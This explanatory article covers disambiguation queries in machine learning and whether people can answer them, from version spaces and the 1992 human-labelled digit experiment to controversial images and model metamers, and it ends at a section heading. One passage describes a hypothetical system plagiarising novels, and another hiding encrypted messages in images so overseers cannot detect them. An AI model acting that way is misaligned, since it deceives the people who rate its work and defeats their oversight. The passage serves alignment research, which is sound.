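# Can people answer the questions a learning system invents to find out what they meant?

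## What is a disambiguation query, and how can it fail to get a useful answer?

A machine-learning system often gets too few examples to determine what its teacher had in mind. Several rules fit the examples but give different answers on cases the examples don't cover. A disambiguation query is a question about such a case. The system finds or builds an input on which the remaining rules disagree, asks a person for the answer, and drops the rules that the answer contradicts. Such queries have a long history in learning theory and more recently have mattered in robotics and in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

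The usual illustration is a story in which an army wants a program that spots tanks in photographs of a field. The photographer happens to take every picture with a tank on a sunny day and every picture of the empty field on a cloudy one. The trained program perfectly sorts these pictures and any others from the same shoot, but its success doesn't show whether it has learned to detect tanks or sunshine. The army could find out by testing it on a picture of a tank taken on a cloudy day.

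The tank story is probably untrue. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects retellings that contradict each other on almost every detail (Soviet tanks or American ones, forest or desert, clouds or badly developed film). The best guess in the essay is that the story began when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a speaker in the early 1960s whether the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Apparently nobody ever showed that it had. The problem is real, though. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, cite a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in place to treat it. A classifier can learn to find the drain, and it then does badly on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Researchers also create the problem on purpose. For *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*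 (2026), they filtered restaurant reviews until every positive one mentioned the ambiance and no negative one did.

### The vocabulary, and why an even split is worth most

A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule that gives a label to every possible input. "There is a tank in the picture" is one hypothesis and "the sun is shining" is another. The hypotheses that fit all the answers received so far make up the *version space*. The *oracle* is whoever or whatever supplies the answers, here usually a person. With a *membership query* the learner asks the oracle for the label of one input, and it may choose any input it likes. If it builds a new input for the purpose, the field speaks of *query synthesis*. In *pool-based active learning* it has less freedom, because it can only pick items from a fixed collection of real, unlabelled data. (A learner can also submit a whole rule for approval or a counterexample,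 which is an equivalence query.)

Suppose that four hypotheses survive the tank photographs and that all four are equally likely. The learner has three pictures it could ask about.

| The label is "yes" if... | A tank under cloud | A lorry under cloud | Another tank in sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| there is a tank | yes | no | yes |
| there is a vehicle of any kind | yes | yes | yes |
| the sun is shining | no | no | yes |
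| the picture is bright overall | no | no | yes |
| **Split (yes–no)** | 2–2 | 1–3 | 4–0 |
| **Hypotheses removed, on average** | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Asking about the sunlit tank eliminates no hypotheses, because all four predict the same answer. Asking about the lorry eliminates three if the answer is "yes", but three times in four the answer is "no", which eliminates only one. Asking about the tank under cloud eliminates two whatever the person says.

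Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, studied the general form of this rule, which is to always ask for the label that divides the version space most evenly, counting each hypothesis by its probability. If every question halves the version space, about ten questions are enough for a thousand hypotheses. Dasgupta proved that for N equally likely hypotheses the rule needs, on average, at most 4 ln N times as many labels as the best possible strategy. He also showed that an even split may not exist. If m points lie on a circle and either all of them are negative or exactly one is positive, each question separates only one hypothesis from the rest, so a learner has to see every label to confirm that all are negative. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) includes a similar greedy procedure that picks, at each step, the labelled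 example that would eliminate the most unintended rules. Choosing examples at random takes more labels there, in inverse proportion to the share of inputs on which those rules disagree.

A learner has reason to invent its inputs because a pool may not contain one that splits the hypotheses well. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, worked out how many extra labels a pool can require when the rule being learned divides the input space in two with a flat plane. For some distributions of data, a pool learner needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε to reach an error rate below ε, however much unlabelled data it has. With freely chosen queries, the number grows only with log(1/ε). For an error rate of one in a thousand, ignoring constants, that is roughly a thousand labels against ten. For other distributions, roughly those whose data point in every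 direction, a large enough pool does nearly as well as free choice.

Theorists, though, count every label equally, whether or not anyone can make sense of the input. Dasgupta preferred pools partly because synthetic queries can be "quite unnatural and therefore bewildering for a human to classify". This problem disappears when no human does the classifying. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes a laboratory robot that designed its own experiments on yeast, each one a membership query about whether a given mutant would thrive in a given growth medium. Its materials cost a hundredth of what randomly generated experiments would have. The robot could get an answer from any mixture it could pour, however odd, because yeast either grows or fails to grow, but a person may be unable to classify an odd input.

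### Noticing that the data permit several concepts

A system has to notice an ambiguity before it can ask about it. In 2016 Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, listed this among eight research problems under the name *inductive ambiguity identification*. In their version of the tank story, the training data show Soviet tanks in sunshine and American tanks under cloud. They want a classifier to recognise that its data contain no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask the user about them, but to consult the user only when necessary. They care about this because people will have to teach advanced systems human values largely by example, the examples will leave things out, and in some settings even one serious mistake is unacceptable.

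The closest existing method Taylor and colleagues found is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where they worked, presents it as a game. In each round the learner receives an input and either states the probability that a person would label it positive, or outputs "ambiguous" and sees a person's label. It loses if a stated probability is off by more than ε. To win, it keeps the models that have done well so far, states a probability only when they agree to within ε, and refines the set with every label it gets. This works with few requests for labels for small finite sets of hypotheses and for simple linear ones. According to the talk, the method covers only very simple classes of models, and the true rule has to be among the hypotheses from the start.

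The game also assumes that the person's label is a coin flip with a fixed bias for each input, and this assumption matters more here. It doesn't account for someone who would decline the question or whose leaning would shift on a second look.

*Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an article on Arbital, a site that explains AI alignment, distinguishes this problem from ordinary active learning. An ordinary active learner often asks about points near its *decision boundary*, the border in input space where a rule's label changes. If it has learned to classify pictures by brightness, it will ask how bright a picture has to be, which helps only if the teacher meant brightness. A human looking at the same photographs would notice that the teacher might have meant tanks, weather or light, and would ask which. The article suggests a few ways to get a machine to do this, such as blocking the concept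 it has already learned and checking whether it can learn a different one from the same data.

Lee and colleagues built something close to that. Their network has several output heads, which are trained to fit the labelled data while making predictions that are as statistically independent as possible on unlabelled images from the new setting. If the labelled data shows cows on grass and camels on sand, one head can learn to classify the animal and another the background. The system then requests labels for the images on which the heads differ most, such as a cow in the desert, and keeps the head that scores best. On tasks where the misleading feature matched the label perfectly, this method did better with four such labels than two methods that fine-tune a network did with 128.

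Those four labels, however, came from existing datasets; nobody showed the most disputed images to a person. Experiments commonly get their answers without asking a person. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a teacher accepts or rejects altered images, but in most experiments that teacher is a second network trained on cleaner data, and a human takes over in only a few. Results like these are good evidence that a few correct answers help a lot, but they don't show how often a person could have given them.

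### Asking about the wrong thing

A system may also find too many ambiguities. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a system that learns what to value from labelled outcomes, with happy human beings rated high and pointless suffering rated low. The data include no mechanical dolls that imitate happiness, so they leave open whether such dolls would count, along with a great many other questions. Soares pictures the system asking about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and only asking whether brains are necessary long after the programmers have lost interest. All three questions split the version space, but counting hypotheses doesn't reveal that people "obviously" care more about brains than about breezes.

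Soares suggested that a system with a good enough model of human beings may already have what it needs to work out that brains matter more, if its designers can get it to use the model in the right way. Robotics now has a small version of this. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee, keeping the cup upright every time but passing a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell from the demonstrations whether the distance doesn't matter or the person wasn't attending to it. A language model first judges which features are likely to matter for the task, because irrelevant questions use up a person's limited attention, and the robot then asks about those that vary a lot. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows two movements that differ in the doubtful feature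 and tells the person what to look at. In simulation, targeting the doubtful feature beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when questions were few. In a user study, the targeting helped, and so did telling people what to look at.

That works fairly well for wind and elevation. Brains are harder, because the method starts from a list of candidate features. A language model that drew up the list would probably include brains, but the system would never ask about a dimension that neither the model nor the designers had listed. The comments on Arbital's article also raise a problem of circularity, since a system still learning what a "user" is, or what a user wants, cannot assume it already has a finished model of its user.

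### Four kinds of failure

Even when the learner picks the difference that matters, the query is *answerable* only if the person can give a stable verdict that reflects what they meant. This can fail in four ways.

The person may be unable to recognise the input. In the Arbital article, a system that has fixed on brightness as the sign of a tank shows its user random pixels of medium brightness. The confused user correctly labels them "not tanks", so the system learns that only quite sunny pictures count as tanks. Something similar happened with real people when a learner asked them to label handwritten characters it had generated, many of which were not real characters.

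Sometimes the person can see what the thing is but has no settled view on whether it is what they meant. MIRI's talk mentions extremely small and extremely large sandwiches, which technically count as sandwiches but are no use as lunch. A better photograph won't help someone decide whether a sandwich the size of a pinhead is what they meant by "sandwich". In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), the mathematician Stuart Armstrong gives a repainted car as an easy case, since it is plainly still a car. The hardest cases are changes in the basic terms used to describe the world, where it can be "really not clear what to do".

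A person can also answer promptly but wrongly, or give an answer they would later take back. In one variant of the tank story, the army wants to tell real tanks from plywood cut-outs. Someone shown a photograph of a good cut-out would confidently label it "tank", then change the label after seeing the back. The learner gets no warning of the mistake, and because the query splits the hypotheses evenly, a wrong answer removes half of them, including the right one. In the table above, a mistaken "no" to the tank under cloud removes both hypotheses about vehicles, and the learner goes on to ask whether the person meant sunshine or brightness.

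Finally, the question may concern an outcome that the person cannot understand well enough to judge. Taylor and colleagues imagine a human rating novels written by a system. The human can follow every sentence and still not know that the system copied and reworded another book, because plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect. In a starker example, a system draws pictures of cats and hides an encrypted message in the least significant bits of the image. An overseer without the private key has no effective way to tell whether a picture contains a message, even if the overseer is more intelligent than the system.

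## What went wrong when people were asked to label digits a learner had made?

The best-known example of a learner asking about things people can't recognise comes from Eric Baum and Kevin Lang of the NEC Research Institute in Princeton. In 1990 they had a method for training neural networks that built its own inputs and asked for their labels. It far outperformed standard training when a computer supplied the labels. In 1992 they tried it on handwritten digits with people supplying the labels, and it did worse than a simple rule that asks nothing. Bary (2015), in *Learning Using Local Membership Queries*, gives this result as one of the main reasons hardly anyone uses query algorithms in practice, despite much theory in their favour.

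### Halving the distance between two examples

Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units Using Examples and Queries*, studied a simple two-layer network. Each unit in the first, "hidden" layer multiplies the input numbers by its own weights, adds them up, and switches on if the total passes a threshold. The inputs that exactly hit the threshold form a flat boundary, which is a line for two input numbers and a plane for three. (For more than three it is a hyperplane, also called a "plane" here.) The second layer turns the pattern of on and off units into a "yes" or a "no". Such networks are hard to learn from examples alone, because a wrong output doesn't reveal which hidden unit caused it. Even with two hidden units, finding a network that fits the examples is NP-hard, which means that nobody expects an efficient method for every case.

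Queries get round this by letting the learner find the hidden units one at a time:

1. Take one training example with the label "yes" and one with the label "no". Since the outputs differ, the plane of at least one hidden unit must cross the straight line between them.
2. Ask the oracle about the midpoint. If the answer is "yes", a plane must cross between the midpoint and the "no" example. If it is "no", a plane must cross the other half.
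3. Do the same with the half that remains, and go on halving. After b questions the learner knows a point on the plane to b binary digits.
4. Step a little way off that point in some direction and search for the plane again, by a slightly more complicated procedure. Continue until there are n points on the plane, where n is the number of inputs.
5. Solve n equations for the n unknown weights.

Suppose the input is a pair of numbers (x, y) and the only hidden unit switches on when 2x + y exceeds 1. The learner starts with (0, 0) labeled "no" and (1, 1) labeled "yes". It asks about (1/2, 1/2), and the answer is "yes", then about (1/4, 1/4), and the answer is "no". Three more questions show that the boundary crosses this line where both coordinates are between 0.313 and 0.344. The true value is 1/3. If a second search finds the boundary point (1/2, 0), the learner can write the boundary as ax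 + by = 1 and substitute both points. That gives a/3 + b/3 = 1 and a/2 = 1, so a is 2 and b is 1.

The learner then repeats the whole search with other pairs of examples. Once it has the hidden units, it uses a standard calculation to find the weights of the second layer. Baum had proved that this works efficiently for networks with up to four hidden units. Larger networks have no such guarantee, because several planes may run between the same two examples and the search can keep finding some of them while missing others. Baum and Lang therefore ran experiments to see how often that happens.

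### An oracle with an answer for everything

Little went wrong when a neural network answered the learner's questions instead of a person. The researchers generated networks with random weights and had the learner reconstruct each one by querying it. On networks with 200 inputs and 30 hidden units, or 100 inputs and 50 hidden units, they first tried backpropagation, the standard method, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. After 150 hours of computing, it was stuck with networks that fitted only 90% of the training data. Query learning reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half. On networks with 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, it found at least 197 of the 200 planes defined by the hidden units in each of five trials, and classified at least 98% of new cases correctly.

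One of two further experiments tested parity, the question whether a string of 200 ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. The method can't learn this as it stands, because it needs labels for points between strings, and parity isn't defined for values such as a half. Baum and Lang therefore extended the definition so that, in effect, their oracle added up the 200 numbers, rounded the sum to the nearest whole number, and reported whether the result was odd. The learner found only 46 of the 200 planes but still got 99.7% of new strings right, since random strings have about as many ones as zeros and the planes it had found were those for sums near 100.

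The other experiment used two interlocking spirals of points, one for each label, a pattern known to be very hard for backpropagation. The 194 training points had white space between them, so the experimenters again had to decide what the oracle would answer there, and they shaded in the whole area. The best version of query learning averaged 29 mistakes on 576 test points, while backpropagation networks of similar size made between 80 and 125.

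In both cases the original problem left the in-between inputs undefined, and somebody defined them before the learner started asking questions. No one had done this for images between a handwritten 5 and a handwritten 7. If a person is the oracle, the method relies on that person already having an answer for those images.

### Two digits and a mouse

Baum and Lang reported the digit experiment in a 1992 conference paper, *Query Learning Can Work Poorly When a Human Oracle Is Used*. Later writers mostly focus on the unrecognisable images. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) write in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* that many of the images the algorithm generated contained no recognisable character, only artificial combinations of characters with no natural meaning. Settles gives nearly the same description and calls them "hybrid characters". A different account,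 by Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, describes a typical query as "a random-looking blur" midway between a 5 and a 7 and reports that people answered such queries very inconsistently.

Bary quotes the 1992 paper, in which Baum and Lang let the person move through the range of images with a mouse and click on one "right at the edge of recognizability". This single click replaced the series of labels that a reader of these accounts would imagine. Baum and Lang had considered flashing up each image of the binary search and asking for its label, but they thought this would produce too many errors.

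This procedure was supposed to produce a flat boundary between two digits, starting from one image of each. Baum and Lang tested the boundary on other images and compared it with five alternatives. Three were ordinary learning algorithms (backpropagation, the perceptron algorithm and the simplex method) that got additional labelled digits from the dataset instead of the clicks, and all three did better. The fourth was the perpendicular bisector, the plane midway between the two starting images and at right angles to the line joining them. It gives each new image the label of whichever starting image is closer, pixel by pixel. It needed no human answers beyond the first two labels, and it also did significantly better. The fifth, a plane through the midpoint at a random angle, was the only one that did worse. The clicks presumably contained some information about the digits, but the learner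 would have done better using the perpendicular bisector, which it could have computed before asking any questions.

Baum and Lang's explanation was that people aren't able to find the boundary pattern. Angluin and colleagues think this is normal, and cite cognitive psychology research in which people are quite inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends. The episode also led them to study oracles that may answer "I don't know".

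The wording of the task may have made matters worse. As an image changes from a clear 5 to a clear 7, it probably stops being a recognisable 5 at one point and becomes a recognisable 7 at a later one, with a stretch in between where it is neither. The learner assumed a single boundary, but two people who both understood the instruction could have clicked at opposite ends of that stretch, and so could one person on two occasions.

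Bary argues in the thesis that the experiment doesn't discredit membership queries in general. One reason given is that the learner relied on queries alone, although it could have had ordinary labelled examples as well. This seems right, and the comparison would have been fairer with a learner that used both. Bary also argues that scanning images for a border is not intuitive, and that it is easy to think of queries that would suit people better. That is true of queries in general, but it is a weak defence of this algorithm. A binary search closes in on the border by design, so its later questions concern images right next to it, whether people answer by clicking or by typing. The experiment didn't show how people would label such images one at a time. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) tested this on a large scale, with newer kinds of synthetic digits.

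### What a band of doubtful images does to the search

Suppose, for illustration, that people reliably answer "5" when a blend contains less than 40% of the 7, reliably answer "7" when it contains more than 60%, and answer arbitrarily in between. The learner's first question, at 50%, falls in the arbitrary band. If the reply is "5", the learner asks about 75% and then 62.5%, correctly gets "7" both times, and is back in the band with its fourth question. If the first reply is "7", the same thing happens on the other side. Only the second and third of its ten questions are certain to get a meaningful answer. The learner ends with an estimate precise to a tenth of a percentage point, but that estimate may fall anywhere in the 20-point band, and more questions would not make it more accurate.

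In *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997) point out that one can still hope to learn when the boundary is fuzzy, because the examples that typically come up aren't near it. People rarely write a digit that is half 5 and half 7, so a boundary at 42% would probably sort real digits about as well as one at 58%.

The learner needs the angle of the plane as well as its position, and it works out the angle from points that lie close together, so misplaced points can tilt the plane badly. If two points on a boundary are 5 units apart and the replies misplace each by 10 units, in opposite directions, the line through the misplaced points is off by about 76 degrees. A plane tilted that far leaves the empty region between the digits and can cut through the real 5s and 7s. Bary says that the 1992 experiment used a variation of the original algorithm, so it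 may have spaced its points differently. But a bad angle would fit the results, in which the query learner lost to a plane at a sensible angle and beat only a plane at a random one.

The method would have been laborious even with perfect answers. Digit images today often have 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 inputs. At ten halvings for each of 784 points, one hidden unit takes 7,840 questions, or about eleven hours at five seconds a question. (This too is an illustration, not the size of the 1992 task.) Choosing the questions more cleverly wouldn't help much. Sharma cites a lower bound for learning a flat boundary from labels when the data are spread evenly in all directions. It grows with the number of dimensions times log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error rate, so it matches the count above up to a constant factor. Letting people click on the border removes the factor of ten, provided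 they can find the border.

### The price of asking only about real data

According to Settles, the usual remedy is for the learner to ask only about real inputs. It either picks them from a pool or receives them one at a time and decides whether to ask about each. How much the learner loses by not asking about invented inputs depends on the rule it has to learn.

For the simplest rules, a learner loses nothing by asking only about real inputs. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the label changes from "no" to "yes" at an unknown threshold. Binary search gets the error down to about 0.001 in ten questions, where random examples would take on the order of 1,000. A learner can do this without synthetic inputs by sorting a pool of a few thousand unlabelled points and running the binary search on the sorted list. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) proposed a general version of this, called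 selective sampling, in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*. The learner draws real inputs, which are easy to get when nobody has to label them, and asks only about those on which the rules that fit the labels so far disagree.

Real inputs also have an advantage that counting hypotheses doesn't reveal. Freund and colleagues describe a rule with two independent thresholds, one for each of two types of input. The version space is a rectangle whose sides are the ranges in which the two thresholds may still lie. A question about the middle of either range cuts the rectangle in half. A learner that chose questions only to halve the rectangle could keep asking about the first type forever. Each question would be as informative as a yes-or-no question can be, but the learner's error on the second type would never fall. Their method, *query by committee*, avoids this by drawing inputs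 from the real data, where both types keep appearing. For each input, it picks two hypotheses at random from the version space and asks for the label only if they disagree. They proved that the error then falls exponentially with the number of labels for some natural kinds of rule, including a single flat boundary under suitable conditions.

The conditions matter, because a pool can also fail badly with flat boundaries, even in two dimensions. To explain why, Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, start with a rule that is hard to learn with or without invented inputs. There are n points on a line, and the rule is an interval, with "yes" inside and "no" outside. If the interval is so short that it contains just one of the points, the learner may have to try nearly all of them, as with Dasgupta's points on a circle. Inventing inputs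 doesn't help, because the interval can be so narrow around its one point that questions about the gaps between points will keep getting the answer "no".

Suppose the line is bent into a convex curve, such as an arc of a circle, with the points still on it, and the rule is a straight cut across the page with "yes" on one side. A cut can separate any one of the points from all the others. Straight cuts can therefore label the n points in every way that the one-point intervals could, so a learner that may ask only about those points again needs about n questions.

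The learner that invents its inputs is much better off, because it can ask about the empty parts of the page. If two places are on the "yes" side of a straight cut, so is everything on the line between them, however far apart they are. Wang and Dughmi base a procedure on this. They find a centre such that every straight line through it has at least a third of the points on each side, and they rescale the page so that a square around this centre contains all the points. The learner asks about the four corners. If three of them have the same label, so does the whole triangle between them, which contains at least a third of the points. If the corners split two and two, the learner also asks about the centre and the midpoints of two opposite sides. With at most seven questions, the learner gets the labels of at least a twelfth of the points. It then sets those aside and starts again with the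 rest.

At the guaranteed rate of a twelfth, a thousand points take at most about 560 questions and a million points about 1,110, while a learner that can only ask about points in the pool may have to ask about nearly all of the million. But the questions that achieve this are about corners and midpoints of a frame around the data, and there may be no real data near them. This is harmless when the data are points on a page, but when they are images, the corresponding inputs may not look like anything recognizable.

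When data have many dimensions, a pool of unlabelled examples can replace invented inputs only if it is enormous. In *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025), Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma proved that choosing which examples in a pool to label brings essentially no advantage for flat boundaries in general position, unless the learner has exponentially many unlabelled examples. According to Sharma's statement of their bound for data with a bell-shaped distribution, the number of labels needed shrinks only with the logarithm of the pool's size, so going from a thousand images to a million roughly halves that number. Sharma's own method for replacing invented queries with pool data needs few labels, but the amount of unlabelled data it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when the data are spread evenly in all directions.

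All these comparisons assume that an oracle correctly labels any input the learner invents. Wang and Dughmi leave incorrect labels to future work. The proofs therefore put an upper limit on what a learner loses by using only real data. The learner doesn't get the exponential saving if the person labeling its inputs can't tell what the corner of the frame is supposed to be.

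## What do people see in inputs built to make models disagree?

The 1992 digit experiment left open how people answer when shown invented images one at a time. Vision scientists have since run such experiments, mostly to find out which artificial neural network classifies images most like people do. Ordinary pictures are little help because good networks agree on nearly all of them, so the scientists build images on which two networks disagree and show them to people. The networks serve as hypotheses, and the images as disambiguation queries.

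### Threes and sevens grown from noise

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, compared nine models trained to read handwritten digits. They started from an image of random noise and changed its pixels little by little until model A classified it as a 7 and model B as a 3. To steer the changes they needed a score for how strongly the models disagreed. Each model gave every digit its own probability of being in the picture, so it could also report two digits or none. If P_A(7) is the probability that model A gives to a 7, the *controversiality score* of an image is

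min { P_A(7), 1 − P_A(3), P_B(3), 1 − P_B(7) }

The score is the smallest of the four numbers, so it is high only when all four are high. Suppose A gives the 7 a probability of 0.95 and the 3 a probability of 0.10, while B gives the 3 a probability of 0.90 and the 7 a probability of 0.20. The four numbers are then 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80, so the score is 0.80, which is above the threshold of 0.75 that was used. If B also gave the 7 a probability of 0.90, the score would drop to 0.10, because both models would then give the 7 a high probability.

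Nine models make 36 pairs. The researchers picked 20 images for each pair, 720 in all, and mixed in 100 real handwritten digits. Thirty people looked at all 820 images and rated how likely each digit from 0 to 9 was to be in the picture, on a five-point scale from 0 to 100%. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100%, so someone who saw both a 3 and a 7 could rate both highly, and someone who saw no digit could rate all ten at zero.

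To score a model, Golan and colleagues correlated its probabilities with each person's ratings and averaged the results. No model can get a perfect score, because people disagree and one set of probabilities can't match all of their ratings. The best score possible given this disagreement is called the *noise ceiling*, and the researchers estimated a lower and an upper bound for it. For the lower bound, they predicted each person's ratings from the average of the other 29, which a perfect model of human vision should at least match. For the upper bound, they computed the single set of ratings that best fits all 30 people. All nine models fell short of even the lower bound, so the average of other people's ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did. Some of this may reflect people agreeing that they saw no digit, for example by giving a patch of noise a zero for all ten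 digits.

What people saw depended mostly on the kind of model involved. A *discriminative* model learns only to assign labels to images, and it can use any pattern of pixels that separates 3s from 7s in its training data, including patterns nobody would notice. A *generative* model learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that makes the new image most probable. When both models in a pair were purely discriminative, people could rarely make out a digit. When one of the two was generative, the image was almost always a legible digit, and people gave it the same label as the generative model did.

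This is probably because the image has to meet both models' criteria. A generative model classifies an image as a 7 only if it is close to the 7s the model has learned, and such an image looks like a 7 to people too. The discriminative model can classify the same image as a 3 because of faint patterns that hardly change the picture. Training one discriminative network on non-digits as well didn't prevent this. Scrambled digits, letters and patches of photographs made up four-fifths of its training data, but it still identified digits in images that people couldn't read.

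On the 100 real digits, though, the generative models predicted people's ratings worse than the discriminative ones did. A learner that used only the synthetic images to choose between its hypotheses would have kept one that was worse on real digits.

The researchers repeated the experiment with small colour pictures of animals and vehicles, using seven models and 60 people, with the people split into two groups that saw different synthetic images. Pairs of ordinary discriminative models again produced images with no recognisable object. A hybrid model, trained both to label images and to model their distribution, predicted people's ratings best. A crude generative model that compares images pixel by pixel predicted them worst, although it had done well on digits. People mostly couldn't find objects matching its labels. A generative model makes the images recognisable only if it has learned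 reasonably well what such objects look like.

### Images that only one network can recognise

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for disagreement between a network and a person, without using a second network. A network processes an image in stages, and each stage turns the numbers from the one before into new numbers. The researchers recorded the numbers that a photograph produced at some stage, then altered an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same ones. From that stage on, the network processes the two images alike and gives them the same label. The researchers call the altered image a *model metamer*, after metamers, which are physically different colours that look identical to people.

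People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They did well when the match was at an early stage, because those metamers still closely resemble the photograph. For the last stages, they were close to chance in all ten standard networks, and their mistakes had no detectable pattern, so a learner would have got essentially random answers. The same thing happened with two networks that recognise spoken words. Their late-stage metamers sounded like noise to people, although the networks still classified them as the original word.

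Adversarial training, in which a network trains on images altered to fool it, made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still did worse on them than on photographs. Feather and colleagues also found that other networks tended to fail on the same metamers as people. A learner might therefore test a query on a few unrelated networks before asking a person.

### Half a bird and half a cat

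Noise that happens to produce the desired output from a network is an extreme case. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) studied blends of two photographs, which are closer to the in-between images that a binary search produces. Mixup is a training technique that overlays two pictures and mixes their labels in the same proportion, so 30% of a horse over 70% of a ship is labeled 0.3 horse and 0.7 ship. They wanted to know whether people also see the blends in those proportions.

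Seventy people looked for the halfway point between two categories. Forty-five stepped through eleven blends with the keyboard, and 25 saw all eleven at once in shuffled order. On average people chose the true half-and-half image, but individuals often chose another one. When a pair came up a second time, the typical choice moved by a tenth of the whole range.

Another 81 people estimated the proportions in 2,070 blends, knowing which two categories had gone into each. Their median estimates formed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the true proportions. The estimates changed slowly near the ends and quickly around the middle, much as they do in experiments on faces and vowels. A steep middle would help a learner because only a narrow range of blends would be doubtful. However, estimates differed greatly between images. People judged one half-bird, half-cat image to be 99% bird, and a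 half-car, half-bird image to be 87% car. Perhaps one photograph's outlines hide the other's, but Collins and colleagues leave open why some pairs behave this way.

People's confidence fell as the blends approached half and half. It averaged 0.79 when one photograph made up a tenth of the blend, 0.72 when it made up a quarter, and 0.63 at the midpoint. A learner that selects midpoint blends as the most informative questions will therefore get people's least confident answers.

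When the researchers trained networks on the blends, labels based on people's average estimates worked less well than labels from mixup's own formula. Labels that also used people's confidence ratings, spreading probability over more categories when people were unsure, worked better than either.

All these people knew which two categories were in the picture. Eight others, who knew only that it was a blend and could name any of ten categories, put 38.3% of the probability on categories that weren't in it. The sample is tiny, and part of the figure comes from the scoring, which gives a little probability to every category a person hasn't ruled out. Still, a horse blended with a ship can evidently look like something else, and people who have to divide it between "horse" and "ship" can't report that.

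### When "none of these" is an answer

If a form offers only the labels that the remaining hypotheses predict, every answer agrees with at least one of them, so the learner never runs out of hypotheses. It keeps eliminating them until the rest agree, even if all of them were wrong from the start. If people can answer "none of these", a single answer can contradict every hypothesis. In the digit experiment, ten zeros counted against both the model that predicted a 7 and the one that predicted a 3.

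This needs a task with more than two possible answers. If people can only answer "yes" or "no", a "no" to meaningless pixels always supports one of the two sides, as in Arbital's example of the confused user.

People don't always use the option as intended. In pilot runs of the experiment with animals and vehicles, a minority of participants gave zeros to every image that wasn't a real photograph. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte then told participants that every image contained hints of at least one category, asked them to rate anything that reminded them of a category at 25% or more, and offered a bonus for spotting objects that were hard to see. Participants stopped giving zeros to all these images, but the new instructions also ruled out "none" as a right answer. The digit experiment had no such instructions, so it is better evidence of what people see when they can answer "none".

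When people must pick a label, how often they agree with the network depends heavily on which labels they are offered. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people can guess which label a network gives to images that look like nonsense, even ones "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed their data and found the agreement real but weak. When people chose from 48 labels, they picked the network's label for about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance. None of the 335 participants agreed with the network on as many as half of the images.

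Dujmović and colleagues then varied the wrong options for ten of the images, including a glowing orange curve that the network confidently labelled a volcano. When the three wrong options were picked at random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time across the ten images. When the wrong options shared some obvious feature with the image (for the orange curve, a lighter, a missile and a table lamp), people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, and guessing would have given 25%. So if one hypothesis predicts "volcano" and the other "penguin", many people will probably answer "volcano" without seeing a volcano, and the learner will keep the hypothesis that predicted it.

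Sentences can produce the same kind of misleading agreement. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) looked for pairs of eight-word sentences on which two language models disagreed about which was more likely. For some pairs, they replaced words until the models disagreed. They then asked 100 native English speakers which sentence they would be more likely to come across. All ten people who saw one such pair chose "You can reach his stories on an instant" over "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope". GPT-2 had rated the second sentence more likely, so their answers count against it, but they hardly show that people find the first sentence normal.

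The researchers also paired each altered sentence with the natural one they had made it from. People systematically preferred the natural sentence, even when a model had rated the altered one at least as likely, and all nine models did worse than chance on such pairs. A familiar example among the options can thus partly replace a "none of these" option, because people can reject the invented case by choosing something they know to be all right.

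*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) showed that forced choices can reveal the effect of image alterations so slight that people would hardly have reported seeing anything. In one experiment, people chose the label that the alteration favoured 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. This tells us something about human vision, but a learner can do little with it, because at 52% each answer carries about a thousandth of the information in a reliable yes or no. Settling a single question would take on the order of a thousand answers.

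It is also debatable how far an answer of "none of these" refutes a hypothesis. A hypothesis here labels every possible input, so labelling noise "7" counts against it. But someone who only wants to sort envelopes by postcode may not care what the sorter does with noise. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that discriminative classifiers are trained to tell categories of object apart, not to tell objects from non-objects. Unrecognisable images are therefore weaker evidence of whether a network draws the line between two categories where people do. Testing that requires images in which people can see something.

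### Disputed images that people can recognise

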